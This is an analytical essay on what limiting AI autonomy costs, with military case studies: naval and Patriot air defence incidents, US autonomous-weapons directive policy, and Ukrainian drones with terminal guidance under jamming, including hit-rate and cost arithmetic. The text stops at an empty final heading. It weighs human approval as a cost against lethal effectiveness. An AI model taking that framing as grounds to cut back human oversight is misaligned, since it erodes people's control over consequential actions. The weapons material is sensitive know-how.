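# What It Costs to Limit the Autonomy of AI Systems in Strategy, War, Finance and Science

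## What limiting autonomy means and how its costs are counted

An AI system's autonomy is how much it decides and does without a person's involvement. Armed forces, investors and laboratories value autonomy because people are slow, expensive and sometimes out of reach. They also restrict it, because a system that acts by itself can do damage before anyone notices. A limit on autonomy is any rule or design that makes a system wait for a person, narrows what it may do, shortens its planning or forbids a use. Working out the loss from such limits takes a few definitions, one inequality and some arithmetic about how fast people can read.

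### Autonomy and planning horizon

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. They define an agent as software that takes actions in some environment. They imagine one agent with a fixed model, fixed tools and a fixed request (explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) and vary only the user's part in the work. The user's role ranges from planning everything while the agent suggests search terms, at the lowest level of autonomy, to only observing at the highest. The agent is equally capable at every level. A weak agent can also be highly autonomous. For example, a program with access only to a calculator might run all day with nobody watching.

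The planning horizon is how far ahead, in steps or in time, a system chooses actions for the sake of later results. Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, draw autonomy and horizon as the two axes of a graph. Autonomy there is the share of decisions that the agent takes without a person, and horizon is the length of the run of actions it must sustain to reach its goal. Four systems land in quite different places:

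| System | Autonomy | Planning horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Chess program that a player uses for analysis | Low: the player picks every move | Long: many moves ahead |
| Thermostat | High, over a single small decision | Almost none: it responds to the present temperature |
| Self-driving car | High for the length of a trip | Seconds for braking and steering, the whole trip for the route |
| Research agent that works for days | High | Days |

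If the chess program is connected to an online account and allowed to play, its autonomy rises from the bottom of the scale to the top, while its horizon and strength stay the same. The thermostat is a simple example of what *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes as reactive architecture, in which condition-action rules produce an immediate response with no internal picture of the world. The Defense Science Board (2016), which advises the Pentagon, would not count a thermostat as autonomous. It calls a system bound by fixed rules automated, and says autonomy requires the ability to compose and choose among courses of action. That usage is reasonable, but it makes some capability part of the definition of autonomy, and the cost of a limit is easier to see when the two are kept separate.

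In one real example, Nijkamp and colleagues gave a research agent ten days to reproduce a published result in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), with a person checking on it once a day. The agent woke 211 times to read its own notes, decide and act, and it referred 25 matters to the person, about one for every eight wake-ups. It reproduced the result. This was a single campaign, with no run under closer supervision for comparison.

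*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, a 2025 paper, found no agreed way to classify or measure degrees of autonomy, a gap that formal tier schemes are meant to fill. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, looks at how long agents run without human intervention. This can give a different result from the share-of-decisions measure, since an agent may spend an hour on one job that involves hardly any decisions.

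### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches these roughly to the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" weapons. An autonomous weapon system goes further than both and, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

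The same machine can fall into more than one of these classes. Anduril, an American arms maker, markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out the whole mission cycle alone. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decided whether to engage a target, which puts the human in the loop.

People also drift from one arrangement to the other without any rule changing. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes experienced users who stop approving each step and let the agent proceed, though they interrupt it more often when something looks odd. That may well be a sensible use of attention when the work is code and a mistake can wait a minute to be fixed. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) warn that in military operations, a person who turns from decision-maker into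 supervisor keeps the authority to decide, but the pace leaves no time to think. If the supervisor has no time to use a veto, the veto does not limit the system's autonomy.

### When autonomy is worth most

The Defense Science Board listed six operational problems that autonomy eases, including danger to crews and the need for endurance. Remote control can keep crews out of much of the danger, and remote pilots working in shifts can provide much of the endurance. Autonomy itself is worth using under three conditions.

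In some cases, events move faster than people can decide. The board's civilian example is the American payment card industry, which at the time checked more than 1,200 transactions a second and flagged fraud within 10 milliseconds. A person could not review and approve a transaction in that time, however many staff the industry hired.

Limiting autonomy also causes problems when a system loses contact with its operators. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so an undersea vehicle that needs human approval has to surface or stop. Distance, jamming and operators' need for sleep cause milder forms of the same problem.

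The last is that nobody can foresee the situation well enough to write instructions in advance. Lassiter and Bent note that a purely reactive system can act only in states of the world that its designers fully considered beforehand. Companies often avoid this problem by simplifying the environment, as in a warehouse laid out for robots. The board pointed out that armed forces often have to operate in whatever environment they find, against opponents who are trying to make the machine fail.

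When something unforeseeable happens, a system can still stop and request human approval if it has time and a working link. This takes up somebody's attention. Requiring approval becomes disastrous when the event also needs a response faster than a person can give one, or happens while the link is down.

### Kinds of limit and kinds of cost

Most limits belong to one of five kinds:

1. Approval of each action, with a human in the loop.
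2. Supervision with a veto, with a human on the loop.
3. Narrower permissions. The system acts freely inside a smaller space: it may read files and not delete them, or trade up to a fixed sum.
4. A shorter horizon. The system plans less far ahead, or hands control back after a set number of steps.
5. A ban on a use, however well the system would perform.

Short runs are already normal practice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. Real rules also combine different kinds of limits. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons (since replaced) included a veto, a ban and a narrowed permission. It let human-supervised weapons select and engage targets, other than people, to defend crewed bases and vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks. It also barred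 semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from picking new targets after losing their communications link.

The cost of limiting a system's autonomy is the value lost because of the limit. The limit can delay actions the system could have taken sooner. It can lower the quality of the result, when the system may not use its best plan or a reviewer overrules a good one. It can also require human labour, which is the easiest of these costs to budget for but is hard to predict from how good the system is. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 29.6% of its work and the other needed review of 39.2%, about a third more.

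Limiting autonomy makes some missions impossible, and their whole value is then lost. Delay can have the same effect when there is a deadline. An approval that takes two minutes only slows office work slightly, but it makes a mission fail if the chance to act lasts one minute. Finally, a limited system may do everything its owner asks and still fall behind a competitor's system. Whether it falls behind, and by how much, depends on whether the competitor has accepted the same limit.

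### The basic comparison

A limit is worth having when

H > V + C

H is the expected harm that the limit prevents. It equals the expected number of harmful actions without the limit, times the average damage from each, times the share of those actions that the limit stops. V is the value forgone, which is what the system would have produced without the limit minus what it produces with it. V excludes harm because harm is already counted in H. C is the cost of the people who apply the limit, including the other work they would have done. All three have to cover the same period.

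Suppose an AI purchasing agent proposes 1,000 orders a week and people must review each one before it is placed. One order in 500 is badly wrong, and each bad order costs $5,000. Reviewers who catch 70% of the bad orders prevent $7,000 of harm a week. At two minutes an order, the review takes about 33 hours, which costs $2,000 at $60 an hour. The review saves money if the delay costs the firm less than $5,000 a week. With a 20% catch rate, reviewers prevent only $2,000 of harm, and the review breaks even only if the delay costs nothing.

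Much therefore depends on the catch rate, and the evidence about it is discouraging. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users facing repeated prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. They also raise an older concern from automation research, that operators lose skill as machines do more of the work. A catch rate measured in the first week may therefore overstate the rate in the tenth month. Organisations can at least measure their own rate by slipping known-bad outputs into the approval stream and counting how many the reviewers stop, as *Risks and Controls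 for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends.

A limit need not cover every action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a simple model of partial review. Let *a* be the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* the cost of reviewing one action, and *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action. Errors spread through later actions that nobody checked either, so harm per action rises with *a*, at a rate β. The expected cost per action is then

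(1 − a)c + a·h(1 + βa)

and, when *h* is below *c*, it is lowest at a = (c − h)/(2βh), or at full autonomy if that comes out above 1. When harm per action is about a third of the review cost, the paper's optimum leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. At four fifths of the review cost the figure is 8%, and once harm exceeds review cost it is zero. These results fit a β of about 1.5, which would mean that an unreviewed action does two and a half times as much harm when nobody reviews anything as when people review nearly everything. The model is conceptual, and nobody has estimated β from data. It also assumes that review stops all harm and delays nothing, and both assumptions favour review.

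*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) counts costs in a similar way, but separately for each situation. It assigns a low cost to each decision the system makes alone, a higher cost to each decision the system refers to a person, and a penalty to each error the system makes alone. This lets a designer require approval only in situations where the system tends to go wrong, which gives more safety per hour of review than requiring it for a flat percentage of decisions.

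V and C show up in budgets and schedules, but H is harder to estimate. It is often a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss, and neither number is well known. A comparison that accounts for this uncertainty will often give a range for H that runs from below V + C to above it.

### Review capacity

Review capacity is the number of decisions the available people can properly examine in a given time. An officer who needs two minutes per decision can examine 30 an hour. If the system proposes 300 an hour, nine in ten must wait, be dropped or go through unexamined.

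Suppose a system makes 300 proposals an hour and an officer needs two minutes to judge each one. The officer can review only 30 an hour. If the rest wait, an eight-hour shift ends with 2,160 proposals in the queue, which would take 72 hours to review. If the officer drops them, the system delivers a tenth of what it could. If the officer approves them unread, the system keeps its pace but the limit is only nominal. Dividing the time equally among all the proposals is hardly better, since it leaves 12 seconds for a two-minute judgement.

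The office needs eleven officers, because ten would only match the average rate at which proposals arrive. When proposals arrive at irregular intervals, the queue stays stable only if that average rate is below capacity. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) builds this standard result into its rules for reviewing institutions. If the next version of the system is twice as fast, the office will need about twice as many officers.

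The alternative is to sort actions by how much they need human review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes that automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and that people review irreversible, high-impact or unfamiliar ones. When the load still exceeds what reviewers can sustain, the operator slows the system, pauses its less important work or adds staff. If a filter could reliably pick out the 30 most dangerous proposals in every 300, one officer would preserve most of H with a tenth of the labour, but this depends entirely on the filter's accuracy. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes holding only the action that needs a person and letting the system continue with whatever does not depend on it, because a bottleneck tempts organisations to cut back the oversight itself.

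Software firms now face this problem. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, observes that if a human must read every line, coding agents can produce no more than humans can review. Bhati cites a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 100,000 developers, in which autonomous agents raised the number of code changes by 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. Review is one plausible reason for the gap, along with testing, integration and a shortage of things worth releasing. The study does not measure how much each contributes.

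### The same system, with and without the limit

The developer figures compare people who have agents with people who do not, so they measure what agents add rather than what a limit on agents takes away. Suppose staff working by hand settle 20 cases an hour, an AI system with human approval settles 30, and the same system without approval settles 300. The limit reduces output by 270 cases an hour. Comparing the unrestricted system with manual work gives a difference of 280, which overstates the loss by ten. Comparing the restricted system with manual work shows a gain of ten and leaves out the loss, so advocates on either side can pick the comparison that suits them.

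A fair estimate therefore holds the model, the tools and the task fixed and changes only the person's role, as Feng and colleagues do in their example. This is rarely possible with field data. Claude Code users who let the agent run are more experienced than those who approve each step, and they may well give it different work, so the difference in their results does not measure the cost of approval. For office work, an experiment could measure that cost by randomly assigning the same tasks to the same agent with and without approval. Such experiments are mostly ruled out for weapons, so estimates have to come from simulations, exercises and the records of systems switched from one mode to the other.

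Organisations rearrange work around a limit, for example by filtering proposals or letting independent tasks continue, so even a clean comparison probably overstates the lasting delay if it is made in the first month.

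## Missile and drone defence: when approval takes longer than the attack

Warships and air-defence batteries have had a switch between human approval and automatic fire since about 1980. Crews have used both settings in combat and made fatal mistakes in both. Their record is closer than most weapons' to a comparison of the same machine with and without a limit on its autonomy.

### From detection to firing

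A defensive system follows much the same steps whatever it fires. Radar detects an object, and repeated detections turn it into a track with a position, course and speed. The system tries to identify the track, partly by sending a coded radio query that friendly aircraft should answer (identification friend or foe, or IFF). Software then ranks the tracks by threat, assigns an interceptor or gun to the most threatening, and works out when to fire. The system's operating modes differ mainly in whether a person or the software gives the command to fire.

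Phalanx is a ship's last defence against missiles, a 20-millimetre gun with its own radar and a range of about 1.5 km. In manual mode it searches for targets, tracks them and recommends firing, and a sailor presses the button. In automatic mode it fires at whatever meets its criteria for speed and course. On standby it does not fire.

Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers, controls interceptors with a much longer range. Officers write its firing rules in advance, based on a track's speed, height, heading and identity. If the crew requires approval, Aegis prepares each engagement and waits for a person to approve it. In its most automatic setting, it fires at any track that meets an active rule unless somebody stops it, so the crew uses its judgement beforehand, when writing the rule and deciding when to turn it on. Patriot, the US Army's ground-based system, can also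 be set so that either an operator orders each engagement, or the battery fires by itself and the operator can only stop it.

### The time budget

The curve of the Earth hides a missile that flies just above the waves until it is close. A ship's radar 20 metres above the sea first detects a missile flying at a height of 3 metres when it is about 25 km away. At 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound, the missile takes 83 seconds to reach the ship, and at 850 metres a second it takes 29.

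The crew cannot use all of that. A ship wants to hit the missile well out, say at 6 km, so that the gun is still available if the interceptor misses. The interceptor needs time to get there, and the system needs time to form a track, identify it and launch. If *R* is the distance at first sight, *D* the distance of the interception, *v* the missile's speed, *u* the interceptor's average speed and *s* the seconds for tracking, identification and launch, the time left for a person is

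(R − D)/v − D/u − s

With round figures of 1,000 metres a second for the interceptor and 10 seconds for *s*, the budget looks like this:

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From first sight to impact | 83 s | 29 s |
| Last 6 km, too late for the interceptor | −20 s | −7 s |
| Tracking, identification and launch | −10 s | −10 s |
| Interceptor's flight | −6 s | −6 s |
| Left for a person | 47 s | 6 s |

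In forty-seven seconds, a trained officer can look at a track, ask a question and decide, but in six seconds the officer can press a button and hardly has time to check whether that is right.

Approval also takes time that could be used for a second shot. Suppose the crew wants to fire an interceptor, take 3 seconds to see whether it hit, and fire again if it missed. Against the slower missile, that still leaves about 36 seconds for the first decision. Against the faster one, the ship would have to fire the first interceptor before its radar could detect the missile, so even a fully automatic ship must fire two interceptors at once or accept a single try.

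If a salvo of four missiles arrives and one officer judges them in turn, the remaining time allows about 12 seconds for each at the lower speed and a second and a half at the higher. This is the review capacity problem with a deadline measured in seconds, and queuing doesn't help because missiles still waiting for review will hit the ship. The officer can approve all four at once in the time it takes to approve one, but without checking each target separately, the officer might not notice an airliner that the software has wrongly put in the group.

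An aircraft with a radar can also give the crew more time, because it can detect missiles beyond the ship's horizon. If it passes on a good track at 100 km, the crew has about 95 seconds for the faster missile instead of 6. How much requiring human approval weakens the defence therefore depends a good deal on the fleet's other equipment.

### What each setting has cost

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx, a gun that can fire by itself, was on standby. Iraq and the United States were not at war, and the Gulf was full of friendly and neutral traffic that the gun might have hit if left to fire automatically.

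The crew of the Stark would have had time to approve a shot at the first missile if they had known it was coming, although the attack is often described as a case of humans reacting too slowly. The pilot fired that missile from about 22 nautical miles (41 km), so it took more than two minutes to arrive. The crew did not detect either missile on the ship's sensors, and a lookout saw the first only seconds before it hit. The Navy's investigation blamed the captain and the officers on watch for misjudging the threat, and found that the rules of engagement had allowed them to defend the ship.

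With the gun on standby, every defence the ship had depended on the crew noticing the attack. Automatic mode might not have saved them, though, because the gun stood at the stern and the missiles came from ahead on the port side, where the superstructure was in the way. The 37 deaths are therefore probably best read as an upper limit on the number caused by leaving the gun on standby.

Automatic mode has also led to friendly fire. In February 1991, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett, in automatic mode, fired at a cloud of decoy chaff from the battleship USS Missouri and hit the battleship, though nobody died. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people.

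The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and showed it heading for the battery. The crew sent an IFF query and got no answer. According to the British board of inquiry, they had about a minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and to trust the system. The board also found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course. So a person did decide to fire, and had much longer than the 6 seconds above. But the crew had little to check the software's classification against, because much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

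On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the Patriot system had misclassified as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), crews were by then keeping launchers on standby as a precaution. An officer saw what looked like an incoming missile and ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the order took the launchers off standby.

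A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 on Patriot's performance in the 2003 Iraq war. It found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft (IFF) performed poorly. It also found that the system's largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war. Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles, at least eight of them successfully, and wrongly fired on two friendly aircraft during about 41,000 coalition sorties. Friendly aircraft made up two of the eleven targets in these figures because there were so few missiles to engage, even though the error rate was only about one in 20,000 flights.

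The task force recommended more operator involvement and control. Because there were only nine missiles in the whole campaign, this would usually have weakened the defence very little, but it would have weakened it more in the kind of raid Patriot's designers had in mind.

More human control alone would not have solved the problem. In July 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, more than died in all the other incidents described here combined. People made the decision to fire, about seven minutes after the airliner took off. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, while crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them.

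### Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced the 2012 directive, sets American policy on the switch. It counts a weapon as autonomous if it selects and engages targets by itself, even if an operator can override it. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft but not a general type of aircraft. An officer therefore seems to remain in the loop when approving four tracks together, but not when switching on a rule for anything fast and inbound.

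Autonomous weapons, including any with both kinds of mode, normally need a senior review. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before fielding. They check, among other things, that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that the weapon stays within a set time and area, and that tests cover enemy attempts to fool it. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

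Missile defence is exempt from senior review if the weapons are supervised and used for local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks. The 2012 directive already allowed such weapons, and the 2023 text extends the exemption to the defence of deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. Ordinary testing and legal review still apply. Operators must also be able to end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable, which is easier to guarantee in a slow raid than in a fast one. A supervisor with only 6 seconds to act may be able to stop the second shot but not the first.

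The exemption fits the argument in *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026). Drawing on his experience as a Ranger platoon leader whose order to fire wounded two fellow Rangers, Ramos argues that autonomous weapons may work in open sky and ocean, where there is little clutter, but cannot replace judgement in close ground combat. Patriot's record suggests that even the sky is a simple environment only when identification works.

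The directive has probably held back development less than its reputation suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, and that human judgement does not have to mean manual control of each shot. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. But a former official whose office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that many people inside the department believed such weapons were prohibited. That belief may have stopped people from proposing useful systems, though nobody seems to have measured this effect.

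On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, requiring the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, but as of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

Much of the argument has been about definitions. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Bondar and Mande want "autonomous weapon system" to cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons, because people still tend to picture the drone or missile. Noah Tan, in Just Security, would rather tighten the present definitions than replace them. Sari (2026) notes that there is no generally accepted account of what "selecting" a target involves, which is a difficulty for both positions.

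The broader definition would change little for ships, because Aegis is already software that picks targets for separate interceptors. It could matter for a network that assigns targets to batteries across a country. Such a network might count as an autonomous weapon but be too spread out to qualify for an exemption written for local defence, and it would then need the senior review.

Senator Ruben Gallego warned in a letter that a rushed update to the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy could lead to friendly fire, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He also warned that an enemy might deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into firing on friendly forces so that an ally withdraws access to its bases. The Senate Armed Services Committee has drafted a bill that would write the review into law. According to the Arms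 Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would also require a means of manual control, records of how systems select targets, and a central store of failures and near misses. That store would be valuable for estimating the losses under each mode, since the public evidence still consists largely of a few disasters.

### Interceptor drones

Ukraine now uses small, cheap drones to bring down the long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. CSIS counts roughly 5,300 Russian Shahed-type drones in October 2025, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles.

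A Shahed, by contrast, flies at about 50 metres a second, so a defender who sees it at 25 km has more than eight minutes. Approving one interception is easy, but the number of drones makes defence difficult. October's total averages about 170 a day. If a day's drones all came within two hours and each interception occupied a crew for ten minutes, Ukraine would need 15 crews even if every crew could reach every drone. In practice it would need more, because raids are spread over a large country. Frontline units are already at 50 to 60% of their authorised strength, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*.

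That article describes one Ukrainian interceptor, Octopus, as designed to detect and destroy drones without a person approving each interception. By its account, people set the rules of engagement beforehand and supervise, much as they do with Phalanx in automatic mode, and it compares Octopus to the weapons that the American exemption covers. But it is an opinion piece and cites neither a manufacturer nor a defence ministry for its description of Octopus. According to CSIS, nobody has yet fielded a drone that is truly autonomous from start to finish. Both accounts could be true if people or outside radars find the target and launch the interceptor, but the public evidence does not establish who or what performs each step.

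There is better evidence for more limited autonomy. The Cipher Brief reports that most systems in Ukraine still have an operator in or on the loop, and use autonomy for tasks such as terminal guidance, which steers the drone over the last stretch to its target. With such an interceptor, a person still picks the target and decides to attack it.

The Cipher Brief also argues that requiring approval for every interception in a mass attack can lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire within fractions of a second, but it gives no figures. Fractions of a second hardly matter against a Shahed, and an operator could approve interceptions for a whole group of drones minutes before they arrive. The number of deaths is more likely to depend on whether each interceptor needs its own pilot. If it doesn't, a few people can approve many interceptions, and most of the labour can be saved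 while still requiring approval.

A mistake also does less harm than it did with Patriot. Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights in February 2022, and during heavy attacks hostile drones far outnumber its own crewed aircraft. Around a busy airport in peacetime, the same interceptors would face odds much closer to those of 2003, with thousands of friendly flights for each real target.

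## Ukrainian strike drones: losing the radio link to the operator

Unlike a warship's crew, who may have too little time to approve a shot, the pilot of a Ukrainian attack drone usually has enough time but often loses the radio link. Most of these drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot steers into the target while watching the drone's camera through goggles. Ukraine now equips many of them with software that finishes the attack without the pilot, so their hit rates roughly indicate how many more attacks fail when a human must steer all the way to the target.

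### How jamming cuts the link

An FPV drone receives the pilot's commands over one radio signal and sends back its camera picture over another. A jammer transmits strong noise on the same frequencies, so the receivers can no longer pick out the signals. The pilot then cannot see the picture or steer the drone, and it usually crashes.

Russia jams the radio link between Ukrainian drones and their operators in two ways, according to Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, March 2025). Small jammers on valuable equipment cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres and cut the link on a drone's final approach. Large jammers with their own generators cover much wider areas. Hills and buildings also block the signal as a drone descends, and Ukraine's own jammers bring down Ukrainian drones. Even a working link can have a delay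 of two or three seconds, in which a truck at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres.

### Flying the last stretch alone

With terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone to within sight of the target, places a cursor on it and flips a switch. In a module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, one algorithm then tracks the target across camera frames while another flies the drone towards it. A neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as the view changes. The camera and computer are on board, so the drone needs no radio signal after the pilot flips the switch. The module costs $50 to $100.

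The pilot has to lock on to the target before the drone enters the jammed area. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes another Ukrainian module, Underdog, which could at first lock on from 400 metres. That left the pilot only 100 to 200 metres outside a small jammer's range in which to lock on. By summer 2025 Underdog could lock on from 2,000 metres. Against wider jamming, some drones have a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the signal returns, but this works only if the jamming ends before the drone reaches the target.

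The newspaper also describes an attack on a warehouse in the border village of Borysivka. Russian jammers had already stopped two attempts by another pilot using ordinary drones. A different crew then used a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The pilot and navigator agreed on the building and released the drone. It lost its link on the way down but still hit the wall. Under the Pentagon's directive, this would be a semi-autonomous weapon because people picked the target.

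### What the hit rates show

Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, and one or two drones can do what used to take eight or nine. Several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on the percentages. The evidence is informed opinion, some of it from people who sell the equipment, rather than a controlled trial.

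In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) reports that, by his manual drone team's own count, 43% of its sorties hit the target and exploded. The rate falls to 20–30% if it includes missions the team declined because of weather, faults or jamming.

If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the expected number of attempts per hit is 1/*p*:

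| | Success rate | Attempts per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Manual drones, CSIS's main comparison | 10–20% | 5–10 |
| Highly skilled pilots, CSIS | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| Jajcay's team, sorties flown | 43% | 2.3 |
| Jajcay's team, with declined missions | 20–30% | 3.3–5 |
| Terminal guidance, CSIS | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 |

The CSIS figures are consistent with each other, since eight or nine drones per hit implies a success rate of 11 to 13%. But CSIS's summary, that autonomous navigation makes success three to four times more likely, holds only if the starting rate is 20%. If the starting rate is 10%, success becomes seven to eight times more likely. Compared with highly skilled pilots, autonomous navigation makes success 1.4 to 2.7 times more likely.

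Jajcay's records allow a better estimate for one team. Enemy jamming brought down the drone on 31% of its sorties. If terminal guidance had saved all of these sorties, the team's success rate would have been 74%, or about 68% after allowing for warheads that fail to explode. Requiring a pilot to steer all the way to the target therefore lost this team at most about two hits for every three it made.

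The 1/*p* formula doesn't hold when the same jammer stops one drone after another, as at Borysivka. An unprotected target may need two manual drones, but no number of them will reach a well-protected one. An average across targets doesn't show that requiring manual control makes the mission against the protected target fail.

Jajcay puts the materials for a sortie at about $500. At that price, a hit costs $2,500 to $5,000 at CSIS's success rates for manual control and about $1,160 at his own team's rate. With a $100 module and a success rate of 70–80%, a hit costs $750 to $860. The module pays for itself if it raises the success rate by a fifth. It also saves training time, because soldiers can learn the autonomous functions in a day or less, while the basic Ukrainian course for manual pilots takes about five weeks.

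A drone that hits its target may still achieve little. CSIS notes that guided drones strike within a "reasonable radius", which may disable a tank without destroying it. Most of Jajcay's sorties were against targets that another weapon had already struck, and a mortar shell costs less than $100. None of these sources counts strikes on the wrong target, so they provide little evidence of the harm that human control prevents.

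People chose the targets for both the manual and the guided drones. The difference in hit rates can therefore be used to estimate how much banning autonomous flight under jamming would lower the hit rate, but not the effect of banning autonomous target selection.

### Moving targets and fibre-optic cable

Three months after the CSIS study, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found that neither army was using AI drones at scale. It cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested the technology for almost two years and still considered it raw. The drones had trouble following moving targets. FPV cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres, and quadcopters struggled to get close enough to lock on. Video from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet drone locking onto an armoured vehicle, then swerving into a pile of debris.

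Some of these problems eased quickly. In a test in summer 2025, Underdog kept closing on a moving car for half an hour, whatever the driver did, though this was in daylight on open ground with no other traffic. By the end of the year, its maker had supplied more than 50,000 modules. Yet Ukrainian technicians told The New York Times that AI-guided weapons were still brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control. A skilled pilot with a good radio link can aim for a tank's weak point, but a guided drone can reach the tank even without a good link, so guided drones can be less accurate and still have a higher hit rate.

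Both armies also turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the commands and the picture. Nobody can jam the cable, and the pilot keeps control until impact. Jajcay notes that the cable can snag and makes circling a target risky, and that a drone with 10 km of cable costs about twice as much as a radio model. Supplies were also short when he wrote in mid-2025. Still, cables let pilots keep control at short range, so a ban on autonomous flight would be less of a handicap there than a comparison with jammed radio drones suggests.

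### Mid-range drones and the Hornet

A drone on a 10 km cable cannot reach a supply convoy 100 km behind the front. In 2026, AI guidance spread to strikes at such distances. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026), Axe dates its large-scale use to 2025 on FPV drones and 2026 on fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones. Very cheap aircraft are starting to use it too. *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500* (Amir, 2026) describes a drone with terminal guidance that reportedly hit Russian logistics 110 km away.

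The best-known mid-range model is the Hornet, a 15 kg fixed-wing drone from Schmidt's company Perennial Autonomy. A defence source told the military publisher Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, or about 110 a day (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). The source said that the Hornet had a range of over 200 km and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. In all of 2024, Ukraine ordered nearly 2 million drones, of which 10,000 were known to have AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*.

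"Targeting" here seems to mean that software finds possible targets and a person picks one. Shumlianskyi (2026), in *American Hornet*, drawing largely on Russian analyses of wreckage, describes a drone that flies its route alone, detects objects and labels them by type on the operator's screen. The operator decides which to attack. UNITED24 Media gives a similar account, in which the operator gives approval over the Starlink satellite network. But Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* says the AI's exact role is hard to establish. Shumlianskyi also mentions Hornets that changed target and attacked infantry, but either the software or the operator could have chosen the new target.

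Shumlianskyi puts the usual lock-on distance at 300 to 500 metres, which a Hornet covers in 9 to 18 seconds at its cruising speed of 100 to 120 km/h. In that time the operator can choose between labelled vehicles but can't investigate whether a truck is carrying soldiers or civilians, unless the drone circles or the operator has other information. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers and an exception for time-critical defence. A Hornet would fly about 140 to 170 metres in five seconds, so the rule would be easy to meet from 500 metres but would leave little time to spare from 300.

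### Drones that choose their own targets

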